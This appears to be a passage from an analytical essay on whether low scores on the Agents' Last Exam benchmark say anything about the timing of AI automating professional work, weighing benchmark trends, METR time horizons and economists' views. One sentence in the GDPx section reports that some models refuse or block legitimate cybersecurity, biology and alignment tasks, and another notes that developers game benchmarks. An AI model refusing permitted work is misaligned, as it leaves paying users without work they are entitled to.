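Sun also expected some jobs to be disrupted while pass rates were still fairly low. Repetitive work in any industry produces a lot of data that developers can easily collect, check and train on, so agents should learn it sooner. Occupations made up mostly of routine procedures would therefore be disrupted before roles that depend on decisions. This account of training is plausible, though Sun didn't offer test results for it. If it is right, a low average score across 55 occupation groups is weak evidence that a clerk whose work is mostly routine is safe from disruption.

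Sun and colleagues give a similar warning. They expect better training data and methods to make agents more capable, and think that agents may reshape labor markets, particularly entry-level jobs held by people with degrees. They offer the exam as an early signal that could help workers, employers and governments prepare, which makes sense only if the scores might rise.

### What would count as readiness

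Sun and colleagues also claimed that an agent that passes the exam in a profession "demonstrates readiness" to do sustained, valuable work there. They chose the word "Last" partly to mark this threshold of competence, and they would take saturation as a sign that agents were good enough for industry to adopt. Berkeley RDI wrote more bluntly in its July newsletter that a pass means an agent "can actually do the job".

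In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun acknowledged that developers game benchmarks and that a high score doesn't always mean a good model. But Sun wouldn't mind a benchmark being saturated if it reflected real workflows, because "saturation would mean agents can actually do that work". Agents were "nowhere near reliable" on these workflows in June. Sun said that once they were reliable, the exam would become a way to confirm that they were ready to deploy.

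The view in Agents' Last Exam therefore has to change as scores rise. The paper can't treat 24% as evidence that agents aren't job-ready and then dismiss 90% as just a benchmark result. Other people who cite the June scores can still hold that an agent must be able to pass these tasks before it can do the job, but that passing them isn't enough. They would need to argue this openly, though, and it would mean rejecting the meaning that the paper gives to a pass.

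Sun and colleagues don't say what score would count as saturating the exam, which leaves their commitment partly vague. They also plan to replace the public tasks every six months, and Sun wants future versions to include longer tasks and work done by several agents together. If each new set is harder than the last, the top score could stay middling for years while agents became much more capable. Results on the original June tasks avoid this problem, although developers have had longer to practice on them. Sun now regrets the name and said it should have been "Agent's First Exam", since it was a first real attempt to measure the work that experts do and "definitely not the last".

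## The view that low scores will rise soon enough to support short forecasts

Agents would have to gain about 66 percentage points on the June tasks to pass 90% of them by the end of 2027. People who expect automation soon find that plausible because scores on some other hard tests have risen about as fast, and because AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI.

### The record of other hard tests

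Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, rose more slowly. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% when they introduced the exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

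Neither pair of figures is exactly comparable. Epoch revised Tier 4 between the two dates, and Fable 5.2 could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, while the early 2025 models answered without them. But the rises are far too large for these changes to explain.

The table applies each test's average pace to ALE, starting from its 24% pass rate in June 2026.

| Test | Rise | Months | Points per month | ALE would reach 90% in |
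|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 6.6 | April 2027 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 22 | 3.0 | April 2028 |

Amodei's forecast window for AI smarter than almost all humans ends in December 2027. One precedent implies that scores will reach 90% well before then, and the other implies that they will reach it a few months after. These estimates are crude because scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest problems remain. A bigger problem is that people cite these two tests because their scores rose quickly, and a fair sample would also include tests whose scores didn't.

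Past results do show that a very low first score can be a poor guide to the next two years. Anyone who concluded from the 5% score on Tier 4 in July 2025 that AI was nowhere near research-level mathematics would have been badly wrong.

### Whether ALE is the same kind of test

One objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to train on. AI developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to recognize success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, credits the method with driving gains in coding and mathematics. The method helps less with work such as picking the next research question, because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice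 was good.

This objection applies less to ALE than to professional work in general. The exam includes only work that somebody could verify, and code alone grades 93% of the released workflows, so a developer could train on similar tasks. At the June cost of $3 to $10 a run, a thousand attempts at each of a thousand practice tasks would cost $3 million to $10 million, which is small for a leading AI company.

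ALE tasks are harder to get than mathematics problems, which need only a few lines of text and an answer. Each ALE task needs a working machine, sometimes licensed software, and an expert's finished project as the reference. More than 250 experts produced only 1,490 task instances for the exam. Scores should therefore rise soonest in fields where developers can buy or generate many such projects, and a developer with enough money could do that for much of accounting or engineering.

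OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives a rough way to check whether tests of work rise more slowly than tests of mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for the new model beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. These are some of the largest and smallest gains, in percentage points:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 |
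| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6 | 59.3 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model finds its way through unfamiliar environments, shows the largest increase in the table, although OpenAI ran Astra on it with a harness that changed two settings. Progress was uneven on the tests closest to paid work. Scores more than doubled on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, but barely changed on the company's design tasks and LifeSciBench. Progress on ALE was nearer the slow end of this range.

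Scores on some hard benchmarks rise very fast from one model to the next, while scores on others barely change, and a test's resemblance to office work isn't enough to predict which will happen. So the view can't be based on a general rule that scores on hard benchmarks rise quickly.

### ALE in a product launch

OpenAI also used ALE as evidence of progress. Its launch table lists ALE first under "Computer Use", with Astra at 59.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. OpenAI doesn't label the measure, but these are almost certainly mean scores, as Sol's 53.6% is, and so not comparable with the 24% pass rate from June.

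Fable 5's score is 8.2 points higher than the 40.5% implied by OpenAI's figures at Sol's launch, even though the model is the same and Sol's own score hasn't changed. That increase is larger than Astra's gain over Sol. A different harness or effort setting could account for it, since OpenAI gives each model's best score at any effort level. Whatever the cause, differences of a few points in a launch table are weak evidence of how fast agents are improving.

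OpenAI made much larger claims in the rest of the launch. It described Astra as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Brockman offered this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The announcement opened with three tests that Astra had saturated: FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench (a test of computer hacking). ALE wasn't among them, and Astra still lost about 40% of the available credit on it.

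### How METR measures the length of tasks

Many short forecasts start from the length of the tasks that agents can finish, which forecasters can keep tracking after individual tests saturate. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

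To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the probability of success is one half. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are for a person, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

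METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. In May, METR had already warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable readings above 16 hours. The new version added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

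The doubling time seems fairly robust for the tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less certain. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

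However, the same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth was easy to achieve, but that is no reason to expect a slowdown now, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with length outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes.

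### From a trend to a date

A forecaster who has a horizon $h$ and a doubling time $d$ needs only one more number, the horizon $H$ at which the job in question becomes automatable:

$$\text{months to go} = d \,\log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

With a 40-hour horizon at Astra's release in September 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach tasks of one working month in April 2027, one working year in May 2028, and ten working years in May 2029. The last threshold is 120 times the first, but agents would reach it only about two years later. This is a large part of the appeal of short forecasts. If growth stays exponential at this rate, misjudging the required ability by a factor of a hundred changes the date by only two years.

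The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, built its model on METR's horizons. The model predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

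By August, the forecasters had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed about how much horizon growth would speed up. The forecasters came to prefer a measure of how much faster AI makes a company's engineers, which they extrapolate in a similar way.

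Carrying the trend over to accountants or mold engineers takes another assumption. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the growth rate is the same everywhere, even that is a modest delay. A field where the horizon is ten times shorter than in software would be

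$$3.6 \times \log_2 10 \approx 12$$

months behind, and a field where it is a thousand times shorter would be three years behind. This is probably the best quantitative argument for reading ALE's low scores as a lag.

The weak point is the assumption of equal growth rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on the work AI does inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling time, those gaps would mean a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the lag was getting longer. The comparison covers only four months. It also sets a fixed group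 of test tasks against whatever work employees gave their agents, and employees may well hand over harder work as the agents improve. It is still the closest thing to a measure of real work that has risen slowly, and a serious reason not to apply METR's curve to every office.

ALE doesn't report how long its tasks take people, so nobody can place it on METR's scale. It also treats the volume of work differently from METR, which wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task because separate workers could do them in parallel. By that rule, extracting staff details from 1,500 annual reports, one of the jobs in ALE's hardest tier, is a short task repeated many times, and a longer METR horizon might not improve an agent's score on it.

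### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

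Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone ($2^{0.8}$). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

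They then extended the trend in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
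| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree closely, but they aren't independent. Most of them depend on what one or two companies observed about their own research during 2026, and staff can overestimate how much AI helps them. The result also depends on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same conversion gives a speed-up of only $1.3^{0.8} \approx 1.2$ times, which removes much of the reason for the update.

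None of these methods uses ALE scores directly. They are based on the assumption that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly produce systems that can do everything else. A low score in manufacturing or education in June 2026 hardly weakens a short forecast of this kind, because the forecast doesn't depend on agents learning those fields one at a time. Evidence that AI is bad at research would weaken it much more.

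ALE can still test the second forecast, just as it can test Amodei's. If the best agents still fail a third of the June tasks at the end of 2027, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks will not have arrived on time.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, shortened his forecast three days after the AI Futures update. He had long argued that AI systems' limited ability to learn made them less productive, and earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

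AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the fall of 2026, one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set that each carry a $1 million award. Patel accepted that AI was better at settling well-defined questions than at inventing theories, but argued that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, rather than the understanding mathematicians seek, and persistent trial and error can find one.

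This argument is strongest for the parts of AI research where an experiment gives a clear answer. METR's November tests suggest that it is weaker for other parts. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to measure is an important part of AI research, solving well-scoped problems won't be enough to automate it.

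Patel's argument from mathematics and company research doesn't use ALE and is compatible with the June scores. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". Patel expects new systems to do that after AI has automated its own research. Others, including the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a longer wait even after hearing this argument. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

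Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecast something more modest. On November 25, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. His forecast isn't tied to an ALE score, and being a minimal AGI wouldn't guarantee a high score, or vice versa. A typical person can't program a cutting machine or transcribe an orchestra, so a minimal AGI could fail much of the exam.

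| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When | Role of ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Not an input |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Not an input |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not used in the main argument |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Not part of the definition |

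### How well earlier forecasts did

Short forecasts deserve more weight because the people who make them have recently been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that readers would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

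The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised that estimate to about 75% in July. By November, it estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings may be right, because benchmarks and revenue can lag behind a scenario while research inside one company moves ahead of it. However, the two findings support quite different dates.

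A slight error over six months can become a large one over three years. If Todd's rule held for longer forecasts, something promised within three years could take up to nine, and Amodei's January 2025 window would end in late 2033 instead of late 2027. Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI to keep beating cautious predictions, but they don't show that company leaders' dates are right to within a year or two.

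## The view that the exam cannot date automation either way

People who think agents are not ready and people who expect automation by 2028 disagree about how fast agents are improving. Others doubt that an ALE score could show when automation will happen, for two separate reasons. One is that the exam samples the wrong work. The other is that agents' ability doesn't set the pace of automation, so even a perfect measure of it wouldn't give a date.

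### GDPx and the choice of fields

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a rival benchmark called GDPx at the start of November 2026. At the launch, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, said it was a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from the government's occupation lists. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most advanced models pay for themselves. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, named Agents' Last Exam among the benchmarks with this flaw.

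The argument is mostly about price. They wrote that many tasks are already not worth the cost of Fable 5.2. In the June results, its predecessor, Fable 5, cost about $72 for each ALE task it fully passed. A chip designer would happily pay that to fix a fault in a circuit, but a firm that wants names copied out of annual reports might prefer a cheaper model or a clerk.

SemiAnalysis made GDPx's 206 tasks with 14 specialized data companies. The tasks cover chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

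The 12% score is low by design, because SemiAnalysis wanted tasks hard enough to separate future models from one another. It doesn't mean that AI can do only an eighth of the valuable work in these fields. Safety filters also lower the scores, because some models refuse or block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. These refusals limit what a paying customer can use the models for, but they don't reflect a lack of ability.

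The results in finance and law are a bigger problem for forecasting from a benchmark. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly 0 in both fields on GDPx, which gives no partial credit there by default. On ALE, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had mean scores of about 50% to 55% on business and legal tasks in June. A forecaster who looked only at GDPx would expect the automation of legal work much later than one who looked only at ALE, even though the GDPx results came from newer models. The scores differ because the tasks vary in difficulty and are graded differently. Neither benchmark sampled its legal tasks at random from lawyers' weekly work, so neither score estimates the share of that work an agent could take over. This sampling problem is a better reason to doubt dates based on ALE than the one SemiAnalysis gave.

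### What a broad sample is for

Whether ALE samples the wrong work depends on what the forecast is about. An average score is a weighted sum,

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the pass rate in field $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that field gets. For a forecast of AI revenue, the weights should reflect what customers would spend on AI in each field. For a forecast about professional jobs, they should reflect how many people work there.

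A pass rate weighted by AI spending can be far from one weighted by workers. Suppose a group of fields has 5% of professional workers but half of all AI spending, and agents pass 80% of tasks in those fields and 10% everywhere else. The pass rate is then 45% weighted by spending and 13.5% weighted by workers. An investor should care about the first number and a labor ministry about the second. SemiAnalysis is therefore right for its own purpose of tracking the most advanced models where they matter commercially. But a forecast about professional work in general has to include government, real estate and insurance, because many professionals work in them.

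ALE isn't weighted by employment either. Somebody could reweight its results by the size of each occupation, but the estimate would be very noisy because each group has so few tasks.

SemiAnalysis also expects the effects of AI to become more concentrated over time, but falling costs work against this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a result that cost $72 in June 2026 would cost $8 two years later. The newest models may stay expensive, but a firm that needs routine work done can wait and buy the same ability later for much less.

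### Bottlenecks outside the model

The second argument would hold even if ALE sampled work perfectly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a nonprofit research lab to study what stands between AI's capabilities and its effects on society, argues that the pace of those effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. The three regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they don't take a 24% pass rate as a sign that AI is overrated. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea a year and a half earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls AI, electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, however large their effects.

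Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must then go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Similar delays can occur in a plant that molds plastic parts. Suppose a new part takes ten months to bring into production, and three of those are computer work. Even an agent that scored 100% on ALE and did the computer work instantly would leave seven months of cutting steel, molding samples and waiting for the customer's approval.

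Laws can also prevent automation. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on legal advice from AI as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Under such a ban, an agent could pass every legal task in the exam and still not be allowed to advise a client.

None of this implies that automation will come late. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to remove the bottlenecks, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. If the reforms came quickly, automation could too. In their view, the date depends on things no benchmark measures, such as how regulators and managers behave.

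They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They draw this distinction when discussing AI research, and their evidence comes from a project that gives agents long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. This is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, since the project has yet to repeat the tests on newer models.

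Kapoor and colleagues don't apply this distinction to ALE, but the whole exam is on the verifiable side, where AI has advanced fastest. If the gap between the two sides is as wide as they think, an agent could score 90% and still do badly at the parts of a profession that the exam's designers had to leave out.

In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Saturating ALE would be such a milestone. Narayanan does expect the jobs of the future to be radically different, and he thinks the claim that AI is a normal technology holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI rapidly improving itself. Lifland and colleagues forecast roughly that discontinuity for 2027. They and Narayanan therefore disagree about whether AI can take over AI research and what would follow,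 and a score on mold simulations or tax work would do little to settle that.

Another problem with the bottleneck argument is that it gives few reasons to ignore a low score, though it gives good reasons not to infer automation from a high one. Automation requires capability, though capability alone may not be enough. An agent that can't complete an engineer's simulations won't replace the engineer, even if the plant is ready to reorganize. If ALE is even roughly representative of checkable professional work, its scores can help rule out dates that are too early.

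### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to work at Epoch AI, has given dates for some of the progress he expects on the slower path behind his 2040 median. Debating Daniel Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he predicted that in 2027 AI would become able to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

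Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI improves AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, and each improvement speeds up the next until about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

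The fuller argument is in Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay that predates ALE by 14 months. Erdil noted that no benchmark then captured the ability to automate remote work, meaning work that people can do from home. He extrapolated revenue instead, using the chipmaker NVIDIA as a proxy for the whole AI industry:

1. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of wages. That is about $7.4 trillion a year.
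2. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.
3. AI will have automated remote work when its revenue reaches about that level.

The date then depends on how growth continues. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it kept adding the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, that would take centuries. Erdil thought the most plausible path was in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. To see how much that matters, suppose seven doublings are needed and the first takes one year. Each later doubling takes $1/0.7$ times as long as the one before, so the total is

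$$1 + \frac{1}{0.7} + \frac{1}{0.7^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{0.7^6} \approx 26 \text{ years},$$

compared with seven years if growth doesn't slow. Erdil's own median was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten. His precedent for a slowdown was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast after the dot-com crash.

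The third step is the weakest because it assumes that AI would cost about as much as the workers it replaces. If agents cost a tenth of human wages, they could do all remote work for $2 trillion a year. With the same slowing growth, AI revenue would reach that level in six or seven years instead of 26.

Erdil's answer is that agents won't be that cheap at first. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are very easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks. The advantage should shrink further as AI takes on work that human brains do well. Erdil therefore expects AI to need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second,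 all the NVIDIA data center chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million brains. After 20 more years of falling prices, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined.

ALE results support half of this argument. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, which fits Erdil's figure of less than ten. But in June, ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 already cost only about $9 per fully passed task, including the cost of failures, far less than an expert would charge for even an hour or two of work. This casts doubt on the assumption that AI must earn trillions of dollars before it replaces many workers. It doesn't refute Erdil, because his claim is about the tasks that agents learn last, and agents may need far more computing power for the three-quarters of tasks they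 failed.

Erdil described his arguments against a software-only singularity as not very strong, and his timelines have since shortened. In 2025, he gave about a 10% chance that AI progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more computing power. In 2026, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of this within the next three years. His median also moved from about 2045 for automating remote work to 2040 for full automation, which sounds harder.

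### Productivity and employment so far

If agents had already taken over a lot of professional work, productivity statistics should show it. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, while AI models improved greatly.

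Erdil's wage figures allow a rough check on how much automation could be hidden in that number. If agents had taken over a tenth of the work in jobs that people can do from home, at negligible cost, the saving would have been worth

$$0.60 \times 0.46 \times 0.10 \approx 2.8\%$$

of GDP. That is more than the whole year's productivity growth. Unless every other source of growth went into reverse, agents took over much less than a tenth of that work during the year.

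Economists disagree about whether AI contributed anything measurable. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks it contributed a little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and wrote that AI's effects were so far clear only in demand. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimated that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. With the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6% and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower, so AI's clearest effect on American employment up to then was a slight increase.

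Furman had been more specific in July, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He guessed that AI accounted for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% rise in productivity since 2019. By the arithmetic above, that is equivalent to agents taking over about 2% of the work people can do from home. He said most companies hadn't yet used AI at scale, some had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps one in ten had learned how and gained a lot. He expected the others to follow a J-curve, in which results get worse before they get better. He thought productivity growth could settle at around 2.5% a year, but ruled out the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

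Furman also said that firms were using only a small part of what existing models can do. If he is right, a better model wouldn't immediately change much at most firms. His comment is the most direct support from an economist for the view that capability isn't what holds automation back. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more skeptical in the same article, calculating that none of the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 came from an "AI miracle".

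Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June, the month ALE came out. They found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They attributed most of the recent rise in productivity growth to events before generative AI spread. Still, they thought large and lasting productivity effects were likely, and wrote that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us".

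Evidence about particular professions is thinner. The PYMNTS surveys showed that few US finance departments used agents day to day. Mihov said that hospitals' demand for radiologists had gone up even though AI can now read scans, because radiologists who use it get through far more images. He also said that technology companies that blame layoffs on AI were using it as an excuse, and that they had hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

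Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a report on the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An organization can evidently change how it works very quickly if it has good enough agents and wants to use them. Anthropic is an unusually easy case, because it builds the agent, its staff know the tool well, and nobody has to approve the purchase. Although the company had automated most of its code writing, it still employed engineers, who increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

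The national figures are weaker evidence for the bottleneck argument than they appear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would predict slow adoption, but so would anyone who thinks agents weren't good enough yet. An agent that fails three-quarters of its tasks wouldn't raise productivity much even in a firm with no bottlenecks.

### How quickly adoption could follow

People who expect automation sooner reply that adoption will be fast once agents are reliable. A speaker in *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI podcast episode, said AI was already spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the roadblocks people expect "don't seem to exist in practice so far". That claim fits the rapid growth in the number of people and firms using AI at all, but it is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve paper if it refers to deep use inside firms.

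There is a simple reason to expect a sudden change. Suppose a task costs 1 unit to do by hand and $k$ units to check, and the agent's own fee is negligible. An employer who gives the task to an agent with pass rate $p$, checks the result, and redoes the failures by hand pays on average

$$k + (1 - p).$$

This is less than 1 only when $p$ is greater than $k$. If checking costs 30% as much as doing the work, an agent that passes 24% of the time makes the work 6% more expensive. One that passes 60% of the time saves 30%, and one that passes 90% saves 60%. If scores kept rising, employers in this example who had no reason to use agents in June 2026 would have a strong reason soon afterward, so slow adoption in the past would be weak evidence of how fast adoption will be in the future.

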